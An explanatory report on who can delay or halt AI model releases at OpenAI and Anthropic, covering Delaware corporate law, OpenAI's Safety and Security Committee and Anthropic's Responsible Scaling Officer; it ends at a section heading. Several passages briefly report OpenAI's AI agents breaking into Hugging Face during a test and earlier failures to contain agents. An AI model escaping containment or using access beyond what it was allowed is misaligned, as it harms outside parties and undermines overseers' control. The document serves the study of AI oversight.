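# Who can delay or halt an AI release between board meetings

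## How a board passes on the power to stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic build the large AI models behind the assistants ChatGPT and Claude, and each company releases a new model several times a year, either to the public or to selected customers. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, and someone has to decide whether the results and the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. A company's highest authority is its board of directors, but a full board ordinarily meets about once a quarter, and new models now come out more often than that. OpenAI has given part of the decision to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a group of directors, and Anthropic has given part of it to its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff.

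Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the decision either one holds. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in the prospectus that Anthropic published before it listed its shares in November 2026. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told him that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on releases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, gives a fuller answer. Under that policy, the chief executive and the RSO make the "ultimate determination" on deployment plans that follow from a risk assessment. Where a company writes a power down therefore matters as well as who holds it, because some documents are much easier to change or ignore than others.

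### What Delaware law lets a board hand over

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. OpenAI is a nonprofit that has controlled a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Delaware's General Corporation Law sets the rules on who may decide what, chiefly in section 141, *Board of directors*. The latest amendments to that law, which the Delaware law firm RLF summarises in *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), changed three other sections but not section 141.

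Section 141(a) has the directors manage the corporation's business or direct the people who do. They act as a group. Unless the charter or bylaws set other numbers, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, the size of Anthropic's, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can carry a vote. One director acting alone cannot stop a release unless the board has made that director a committee, which it may do.

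A board committee is one or more directors to whom the board has delegated some of its work or powers. Section 141(c)(2), which applies to corporations formed since July 1996, including both companies, sets two limits on a committee. It may not change the bylaws, and it may not approve or recommend matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote, other than the election or removal of directors. Neither limit covers a model release, so a board can give a committee the final word on releases, with the same legal force as a vote of all the directors.

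A board can also give a committee much less power. A committee holds the board's powers only "to the extent provided" in the board's resolution or in the bylaws, so a resolution that tells a committee to review and advise gives it only an advisory role. The board can ordinarily narrow a power it granted by resolution by passing another resolution, with the same three votes out of seven. A power in the bylaws is a little safer, and one in the charter is safer still, because amending a charter ordinarily takes a stockholder vote.

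Under section 141(c), a committee exercises the powers of the board that created it. Delaware News (2025) reported, when Delaware's Attorney General finished reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, that the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. The commercial business sits in the subsidiary, and a committee of the parent has no automatic say over a subsidiary's products. Its authority must come from the parent's power to replace the subsidiary's directors, the subsidiary's charter, or an agreement. OpenAI has used all three in some form, including a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company. One term of the memorandum requires the subsidiary's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, not stockholders' financial interests. That term relies on an exception in section 141(a) that lets a charter alter directors' ordinary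 powers and duties.

An officer is a senior employee who holds authority by appointment and doesn't need a seat on the board. Under section 142 of Delaware's corporation law, the bylaws or a board resolution set officers' titles and duties, how they are chosen, and how long they serve. The statute doesn't list powers for a chief safety officer or require an officer with a veto to be independent of the people whose plans the officer may veto. A company could give the title to someone who is not an officer under the statute. Anthropic describes its RSO as "a designated member of staff", and the role's authority comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which can be changed only with the board's approval.

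By default, stockholders elect and remove directors, so a chief executive who dislikes a committee's decision cannot simply dismiss its members. An employee is closer to the work and quicker to reach than a committee, but may report every day to the executive whose release is in question. Section 142 does not prevent a board from protecting such an employee, for example by reserving dismissal to itself, but does not require it to do so.

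### Recommending, halting and signing off

Authority over a release has three levels. A recommendation is advice that the decision-maker may reject. A power to delay or halt lets its holder stop a release that would otherwise go ahead. A sign-off is an approval that a release needs before it can go ahead.

Company documents often mix powers to recommend, delay and approve. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) describes the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as having all three. The committee had spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and had made recommendations to the full board, which OpenAI adopted. It would have authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It would also approve the framework of criteria that models must meet before launch, but the word "approved" in the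 post does not mean that each release needed the committee's consent. Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group made up of staff only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports.

In practice, a power to halt and a sign-off differ in what happens to a release if the reviewing body does nothing.

| Authority | If the body does nothing | What the body depends on |
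|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The decision-maker goes ahead without advice | A decision-maker willing to listen |
| Power to delay or halt | The release goes ahead | Early information, a quick way to meet, enough votes to act |
| Sign-off | The release waits | A clear rule on which releases need approval, and no way round it |

Under section 141(c)(4), a committee acts by a majority of the members present, so a committee of four that splits two against two over a new model makes no decision. The release then goes ahead if the committee has a power to halt it, but not if it needs the committee's sign-off. The same applies when the committee cannot gather its quorum of three, or when nobody has told it about a planned launch.

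Whether a release goes ahead or waits by default matters most when the body overseeing it knows little about it. A body that must act to stop a release has to learn in time that there is something to stop, and it usually learns this from the people who want to launch. If the release needs the body's sign-off, those people have to ask for it, and the body can delay the release by not answering until it has seen the test results.

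Sign-offs have drawbacks. A reviewer who approves every release may start approving by habit, and one who withholds approval takes the blame for each lost week, which is a strong reason to give way. A sign-off also covers only the decisions that count as needing one. Anthropic's RSO approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so the force of the sign-off depends on who decides what is relevant (under the policy, interpretation is also the RSO's job). A company can weaken a sign-off without changing the formal requirement by classing a new model as a minor update. Still, unclear scope undermines a sign-off only in borderline cases, while a power to halt can fail on any release that its holder hears about too late.

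### What there is to stop

A release is the most visible activity to halt and the easiest to write a rule about, because it has a date. Three other activities can also carry risk, and authority over releases does not automatically cover them.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release. Employees may give the model access to code, computing power and confidential data that no customer would hand over. The company doesn't have to announce this use, so a reviewer may find out about it after it has begun. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But if it uses a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned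 behaviour or automated research.

Halting a training run, the process that produces a model, differs from holding back a finished product because the company loses computing time and may not yet know what the model can do. The fourth activity is testing. Tests are usually a safety measure, but one that gives a capable model tools and a connection to outside systems can itself do damage. An officer who can block a launch cannot stop such a test unless the officer's authority also covers evaluations.

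Under OpenAI's 2025 commitments, the SSC's power to review is broader than its explicit power to halt. According to Delaware News, the SSC may "oversee and review" safety processes for both the development and the deployment of models, and may require mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model. Whether "mitigation measures" could include stopping a training run is a matter of interpretation, which a committee would not want to argue about when it needs to act quickly. Anthropic's wording is broader on its face, since the RSO's approvals cover development decisions as well as deployment.

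### The wait for a meeting

Suppose a board meets every 91 days and does nothing in between. If a problem comes to light on a random day, the average wait for the next meeting is half the gap, or about 45 days. If the gaps instead alternate between 60 and 122 days, the average gap is still 91 days, but the problem is about twice as likely to come to light during a long gap as a short one, so the average wait rises to (60² + 122²) / (2 × 182), or about 51 days.

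OpenAI's flagship releases of 2026 fell on 23 April, 9 July and 3 September, 77 and 56 days apart. If a board meets every 91 days and releases are timed at random relative to its meetings, a 56-day interval has a 38 percent chance of containing no meeting (35 days out of 91), and a 77-day interval has a 15 percent chance. The chance of having no useful meeting is higher, because a meeting held before the test results are in is of little use. If the final results arrive ten days before launch, for example, a scheduled meeting falls within those ten days about one time in nine.

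A board does not have to wait for its next scheduled meeting. Section 141 sets no minimum or maximum number of meetings and no notice period. Quarterly meetings are a custom, and companies deal with notice in their bylaws. Directors may meet by telephone or video under section 141(i). Under section 141(f), a board or committee may also act without meeting if every member consents in writing or electronically. Members can even sign a consent in advance that takes effect if a named event occurs within 60 days. For example, a committee could agree today to halt a release if a particular test comes out badly next month.

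All of this is correct, so the 45 days are not a legal constraint. Boards do act abruptly when they want to. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but could not make the decision last. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. An independent review later found that the board had dismissed him over a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety.

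Written consent also works poorly for contested decisions because every director must agree. Directors are unlikely to be unanimous about halting a profitable release, and if even one disagrees or can't be reached, the others must convene a meeting, where a majority is enough.

The remaining case for standing authority rests on information, attention and what happens by default. Someone has to call a special meeting, and must first know of a reason to do so. Directors depend on management for that knowledge, and section 141(e) protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A committee with a standing mandate can routinely ask for data before anyone has raised an alarm. There is some evidence that this happens. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's nonprofit obligations, cites testimony by the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, in the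 trial of Elon Musk's case against Altman, that his committee had on many occasions asked for more data before a final review.

An employee can give a release more attention than a board committee can. A committee has a narrower agenda than the full board, which also has to consider finances, pay and, in Anthropic's case, a stock market listing. But committee members usually have other jobs. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee too, and a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is likely to follow a model's test results from week to week, as an employee could.

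Of these, a default against release is the hardest for a special meeting to supply. Better reporting can keep directors informed and a conference call can bring them together, but if the company may launch unless they object, the release still goes ahead whenever they learn too little or meet too late. A full board could reverse this default by requiring its own approval. Anthropic has done so for one unusual case, in which the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors already pose similar risks. The board must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of its models, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. A board could also lawfully require a vote of all its directors on every release, but it would then need a special meeting about every two months and would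 in effect be doing the committee's job.

### Eight questions for any such body

The title of a committee or officer indicates little about any of this. The same eight questions apply to OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's officer and reviewers in other industries.

- Strength: does the body recommend, can it delay or halt, or must it sign off?
- Scope: does its authority cover releases only, or also internal deployment, training runs and tests?
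- Default: if it does nothing, or cannot agree, does the release go ahead?
- Who can overrule it? This may be the chief executive, the full board, or a parent company. It also matters whether overruling leaves a trace that anyone outside would see.
- Who appoints its members, and who can remove them? A veto over the person who can dismiss you is worth less than it looks.
- Financial interest: do its members hold shares, or draw a salary that depends on the product?
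- Access to information: does it receive test results by right and in time, or when management chooses to send them?
- Public record of use: has it ever stopped anything, and how does anyone know? Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that companies' governance is hard to judge because the law requires them to publish so little about it.

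## What OpenAI's documents let its Safety and Security Committee do

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board on safety and security decisions for all the company's projects (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, who chairs the board; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

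Altman's seat made it hard to see the committee as a check on him. He would be advising a board he belonged to about decisions he made himself, and Fortune (2024) reported that weeks earlier he had dismantled the team that worked on AI safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that team, resigned that month and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Over the summer the committee gained two members who knew more about the technical risks. OpenAI (2024) announced in June that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, was joining both the board and the committee. In August OpenAI (2024) added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

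On 16 September 2024 OpenAI published a new list of committee members that left out Altman and Taylor. Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. OpenAI did not explain the two departures, but Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, interpreted Altman's as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

In the same post, OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a release "along with the full board". This could mean that the committee and the board each hold the authority, so the committee can delay a launch by itself, or that they hold it jointly, so the committee needs the board's agreement. A board can already delay any launch, so if the authority is joint, the committee still only recommends. If the committee can act alone, two votes could delay a release when only three of its four members attend.

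The board's resolution would settle the matter. The board adopted it by unanimous written consent on 15 September 2024, the day before the post. OpenAI had still not released it two years later, when Not For Private Gain asked for it.

### What California and Delaware secured

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware could object to its restructuring. The company's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Both attorneys general made keeping the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a condition of not objecting. After the restructuring in October 2025, the SSC stayed with the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, rather than the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC.

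The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between Bonta's office and the nonprofit, sets out his terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Jennings's. Under both, the committee can require mitigations, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Executives therefore cannot object to a halt on the grounds that the model passed its tests.

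Neither version of this power includes the words "along with the full board". Under California's memorandum the committee "has and will continue to have" the power, which implies that it held the power before the restructuring. A few days later, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press interview with Kolter, reported that he believed the agreements largely confirmed the authorities his committee already had. This evidence favours the reading that the committee could act alone from September 2024.

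Under paragraph 9 of California's memorandum, the Foundation and the for-profit are to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.

The scope of this right is much less clear. It extends to safety and security "as described above", which refers to the committee's job of overseeing safety "processes and practices" in model development and deployment. Read broadly, that covers every release, as well as training runs and internal use, which are part of development. Read narrowly, it covers only the processes, such as the launch criteria that OpenAI's 2024 post already had the committee approve. The reference to current practice doesn't help outsiders, because OpenAI has never published that practice. Not For Private Gain notes that the company also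 hasn't explained how it interprets "safety and security", and could clarify this by disclosing the contract's wording.

The committee oversees the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its "controlled affiliates", currently the for-profit and whatever the for-profit controls. Microsoft, a large stockholder that also sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, is not a controlled affiliate. The Foundation's control depends on its Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the for-profit's directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock.

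### Who could enforce a halt

If the committee ordered a halt and the for-profit launched the model anyway, the Foundation could sue under the contract or remove the for-profit's directors, but its board would have to decide to do so, and nearly the same people sit on both boards. Bonta could go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which the memorandum names for disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without his office's written consent. Jennings could act for the charity's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. Neither agreement gives employees, customers or minority stockholders any part in enforcing it.

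The attorneys general are better placed to stop OpenAI from weakening the committee than to stop a launch. OpenAI must give Bonta advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a copy of the contract with any material amendments. Senior people from the for-profit must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. But nobody has to tell him that the SSC has ordered a halt, or that someone has ignored one, and the memorandum sets no penalty. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that the attorneys general could also step in if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, because its members owe their duties to a charity. That case would be hard to bring without knowing what the committee had seen.

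Some critics thought the whole structure provided no real control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In October 2025, the public record contained no example to contradict him.

### Requests that nobody has refused

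Kolter described the committee's powers more modestly than the attorneys general did. He told O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's case against Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback when it used its authority.

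A request can be refused, but according to Kolter nobody at OpenAI has refused one from the committee. Until the company does, an outsider can't tell whether the committee has been phrasing binding orders as requests or making recommendations that executives have so far accepted.

The attorneys general's wording suggests a binding power. So does the "final review" in Kolter's testimony, since he said that the committee's requests for data before that review had delayed some models. If launches wait for the review, the committee has something close to a power of approval in practice, whatever the contract provides. That would apply only to the launches it reviews. OpenAI promised briefings on "major" releases in its 2024 post, and the company presumably decides which releases are major.

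### The decision chain inside the company

Most decisions are made before the committee has a say. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has five steps and covers models that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

1. Staff test the model, during development and again before deployment, for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
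2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's summary of the update, it may recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections.
3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The SSC oversees leadership's decisions.
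5. The board may reverse a decision.

The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in any area needs adequate safeguards before release. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. If the advisory group recommended another month of work on such a model's safeguards and Altman rejected the advice, the five steps would not require the launch to wait for the committee's review. The release would go ahead unless the committee learned of the disagreement and used the power that California and Delaware describe.

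The framework gives the board the last step, so it also raises again the 2024 question of whether the committee can act alone. OpenAI wrote the framework six months before the restructuring, when one board governed the whole enterprise. There are now two boards, and the framework doesn't make clear which one may reverse a decision. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework also omits the committee's power to require mitigations. Where the framework and the memorandum conflict, the memorandum should prevail, since it binds the Foundation and OpenAI can rewrite the framework. But an executive who relied only on the framework would not learn that the committee can halt a release.

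The committee's remit is also wider than the framework's. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots' effects on people's mental health. The framework does not track mental health, so a chatbot that harmed its users in that way could pass every test in step 1, but the committee could still stop it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the company's AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, promises to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, so the April 2025 text was apparently still in force.

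That leaves a gap at the Critical threshold, where the framework requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it wrote the framework, which requires it to "halt further development" until it has. The company has since classed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards because the framework contained none. OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but the five steps don't require the SSC to agree before a pause ends.

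In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, and that it largely applies to models deployed outside the company.

For internal work, OpenAI now relies on people who can act faster than a committee. Under monitoring rules in the August post, an automated system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop when they are unsure, whereas under the framework a launch goes ahead if the committee does nothing. OpenAI does not mention the SSC in the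 post.

### Who sits on the committee

The committee had four members when O'Brien interviewed Kolter. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If none of the four has left, it now has five.

| Member | Joined | Role on the for-profit's board | Other roles OpenAI has named |
|---|---|---|---|
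| Zico Kolter, chair | August 2024 | Observer | Professor at Carnegie Mellon; Chief Expert at Bosch and Chief Technical Advisor at Gray Swan, an AI security startup (as of 2024) |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Director | Chief executive of Quora |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Director | Former general counsel of Sony |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director | Retired general |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Observer | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

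Christiano's arrival met a deadline in California's memorandum, which gave OpenAI one year from the restructuring to have at least one Foundation director, besides the SSC's chair, who does not sit on the for-profit's board. Shortly before Christiano arrived, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI still had no such director and that the two directors it had added in July sat on both boards.

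Three of the committee's five members make a quorum, so Kolter and Christiano cannot meet without at least one of the three members who also sit on the for-profit's board. If only one of those three attended, Kolter and Christiano could order a halt by two votes to one. If all five members attended, they would need one more vote. These are Delaware's default rules, and the unpublished consent may set others.

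Directors who sit on both boards owe duties to two organisations, one of which has investors. The conflict is smaller on safety questions, where the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission. But they still have to recognise that a question is about safety, and a decision about a launch date may be presented as a commercial matter, just after a discussion of revenue. California's remedy is annual training on the directors' duties, given by the for-profit's own chief compliance officer and outside counsel.

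Investors also have some power over the directors who sit on both boards. A two-thirds vote of the for-profit's stockholders can remove its directors, though stockholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held about 26 percent at the restructuring, so if votes are proportional to stakes, removing a director over its objection would take about nine-tenths of the remaining votes, which is unlikely. A director removed this way would still sit on the SSC, because the SSC is a Foundation committee.

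The agreements protect the independence of the SSC's chair, Kolter, but not of its other members. Kolter may not sit on the for-profit's board. California's memorandum also calls for a majority of independent directors on the for-profit's board, which itself decides who counts as independent, but it sets no independence test for the rest of the SSC. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and nothing in the memorandum would stop that board from putting him back on the committee. The consent of September 2024 might prevent that, but only OpenAI and the officials it has shown the document to could know.

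### Members' outside interests

D'Angelo has the most obvious outside interest. His company, Quora, has sold access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, through its app Poe, so the committee could delay a release that Quora wants to offer. He is also the only director who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and kept his seat, which is evidence that he acts independently of Altman.

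Kolter's interests are less direct. OpenAI disclosed his posts at Bosch and Gray Swan when he joined the board. Gray Swan, which he advises, is a startup that tests the security of AI models, so the companies that build them are its natural customers. This gives Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, a stake in how OpenAI goes about safety. It need not make him lenient, since Gray Swan would gain if developers had to test more. The attorneys general's agreements do not address this stake.

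Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He has kept his government post, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the day he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

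The Foundation has a financial stake in the for-profit, which Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in September 2026. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the for-profit's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign worries that this rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases. The rule that safety decisions must ignore stockholders' financial interests applies to the Foundation's interests too, but outsiders cannot check whether a director considered them.

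Not For Private Gain goes further and argues that most directors on the two boards have ties to OpenAI's business that could affect their judgement, either as its customers or through holdings in the sector. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), CalMatters reported that OpenAI had not responded when asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence.

### What the committee gets to see

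Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the for-profit's board and its committees. He receives whatever the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety and security. These are strong rights for someone who has no vote there, but he may not learn of a problem that staff never report to the directors. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

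The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the for-profit. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a signatory to the campaign, had told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

The SSC could ask for a team to read test results full-time, and the for-profit would have little ground to refuse. The for-profit must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Whether the SSC has asked for such a team is not public. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the for-profit is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking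 organization". If he sees the Foundation that way, he is unlikely to press for the team.

### The papers that would settle it

Much of the uncertainty comes from two documents that OpenAI had not published at the time of Not For Private Gain's review. The consent of September 2024 would show whether the committee can act without the board, and the contract between the Foundation and the for-profit would show which decisions need its approval. OpenAI had also not published a charter for the committee, as listed companies do for their audit committees. The California attorney general should have the contract, because the memorandum entitles his office to it.

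The for-profit must give the public an annual report on its progress towards the mission, the first due about a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when and how the committee had required mitigations or delayed a release. The memorandum doesn't require the company to include any of that.

A stock market listing would force some disclosure. OpenAI was reportedly planning one for 2027 or sooner, and US securities rules would require its prospectus to describe the for-profit's board committees and identify its independent directors. The SSC is a Foundation committee, so that description could omit it. Disclosure is more likely to come through the contract, if OpenAI's lawyers judge it important enough to investors to file as an exhibit. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive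 the listing.

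## What Anthropic's documents let its Responsible Scaling Officer do

Anthropic publishes the document that gives its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) authority, so anyone can check the wording. OpenAI has not done the same for the resolution behind its committee. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 8 July 2026. It is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026. Section 4 gives the RSO at least six duties:

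1. Propose updates to the policy when it needs them.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of Anthropic's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources.
5. Receive and address reports that someone may have broken the policy.
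6. Make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The second duty is a sign-off, so a release that falls under it should wait until the RSO approves. The third could matter nearly as much in practice, because once a company has promised a partner a new model by a certain month, it has partly committed to the release, even if no one has tested the model yet.

All six duties belong to one person, so the RSO who approves a launch may later receive a colleague's complaint about it.

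### How the chief executive and the RSO decide

Anthropic makes its broadest judgements about risk in its Risk Reports, which cover all its publicly deployed models and come out every three to six months. Staff experts draft each report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks outsiders it trusts for comments. The draft and the comments then go to chief executive Dario Amodei and the RSO, who judge both the assessment and the plans that follow from it.

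The policy requires them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only after that. They must promptly share their decision, the report and the internal comments, but the policy doesn't list comments from outsiders. The directors could still reverse the decision, since a Delaware board keeps its ordinary powers, but they would be asking the chief executive to undo a plan he had already approved.

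The board and the trust must approve the report only when the argument that competitors already pose similar risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The policy doesn't name anyone to judge whether the role is major, which seems to leave that to the RSO as the policy's interpreter. Anthropic also has little need for the argument while it considers its own models' risks low. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An increase of that size does not by itself require the board to approve the report.

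The policy has no rule for a disagreement between Amodei and the RSO. It states that the two "will make" the determination, which fits a joint decision that either can block. The RSO's separate duty to approve deployments supports that reading. But the policy has no procedure for taking a dispute to the board, and it doesn't make clear whom the RSO reports to.

Suppose Amodei wants to launch a model on Thursday and the RSO wants two more weeks of testing. If both must approve, the launch waits unless Amodei persuades the RSO or gets the board to change the policy. He could also try to replace the RSO. The RSP wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or on what grounds the company may remove one. It requires Anthropic to keep the position filled, but a successor could approve the launch. The company's bylaws or a board resolution could still protect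 the RSO from removal.

The RSO has some indirect protection. Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation if they report violations of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. An RSO dismissed over a refusal could therefore go to the directors or the press, which would make the dismissal embarrassing but would not stop the launch.

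### Releases between Risk Reports

Most new models don't arrive alongside a Risk Report. Anthropic published reports in February 2026 and on 14 August, the second covering its models up to 15 July. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 1 September, it released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users.

The policy doesn't name an approver for the separate risk analysis that Anthropic must publish when it releases a significantly more capable model. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* quotes the system card for Mythos Preview, the document on testing and safeguards that Anthropic publishes with a release. Anthropic wrote there that it "generally" follows the same internal processes for updates between Risk Reports as for the reports themselves. That would make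 Amodei and the RSO the approvers, though "generally" leaves some room for exceptions. An unofficial summary of the card by hugobowne, in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, also lists a determination by the RSO as part of the process.

Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) was less specific. It explains how Anthropic compares a new model with the latest Risk Report, but does not name anyone who approves the result. It adds that outside evaluators' findings contribute to launch decisions. The RSO's second duty probably covers this approval, since it is hard to argue that a flagship release is irrelevant to a policy on catastrophic risk. If so, the policy's only firm basis for the RSO's authority over most releases is one clause in a list of duties.

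A series of small improvements can also avoid the requirement for a separate analysis. Anthropic compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has analysed in public, and an earlier system card counts as an analysis, so each card raises the baseline for the next model. Over a year, Anthropic could release five models, each modestly better than the last, and never have to publish the extra analysis, even if the fifth was far more capable than the first. The next Risk Report would have to cover all five, but customers would already be using them.

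### Models that never leave the company

An approval tied to a launch date would not cover a model that Anthropic never plans to launch, such as Model 2, which it disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. The model performed noticeably better than Anthropic's other models on many internal tasks, according to Axios, and employees used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for work that included coding. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

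The RSO's authority should extend to internal models, since it covers development as well as deployment, and the policy also uses the word "deploy" for internal use. But the reporting rules are looser. A Risk Report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This helps catch mistakes afterwards, but to prevent them, the RSO needs a review before employees get access.

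The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* noted that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it gave a model wider internal use as an agent. An early version of Mythos Preview passed an alignment review and became available inside the company on 24 February 2026, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *joanv's Shortform*. That was six weeks before the public announcement. The RSP does not mention the 24-hour review, so Anthropic could shorten or drop it without the board approval that a change to the policy needs. It would still have to report a noteworthy change in any safeguard that a Risk Report had described.

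Anthropic also published version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, along with its first Risk Report under the new rules. joanv asked whether that report should have covered Mythos. That depends on what Anthropic had determined about the model's risks by that day, which outsiders can't check.

### The promise to pause

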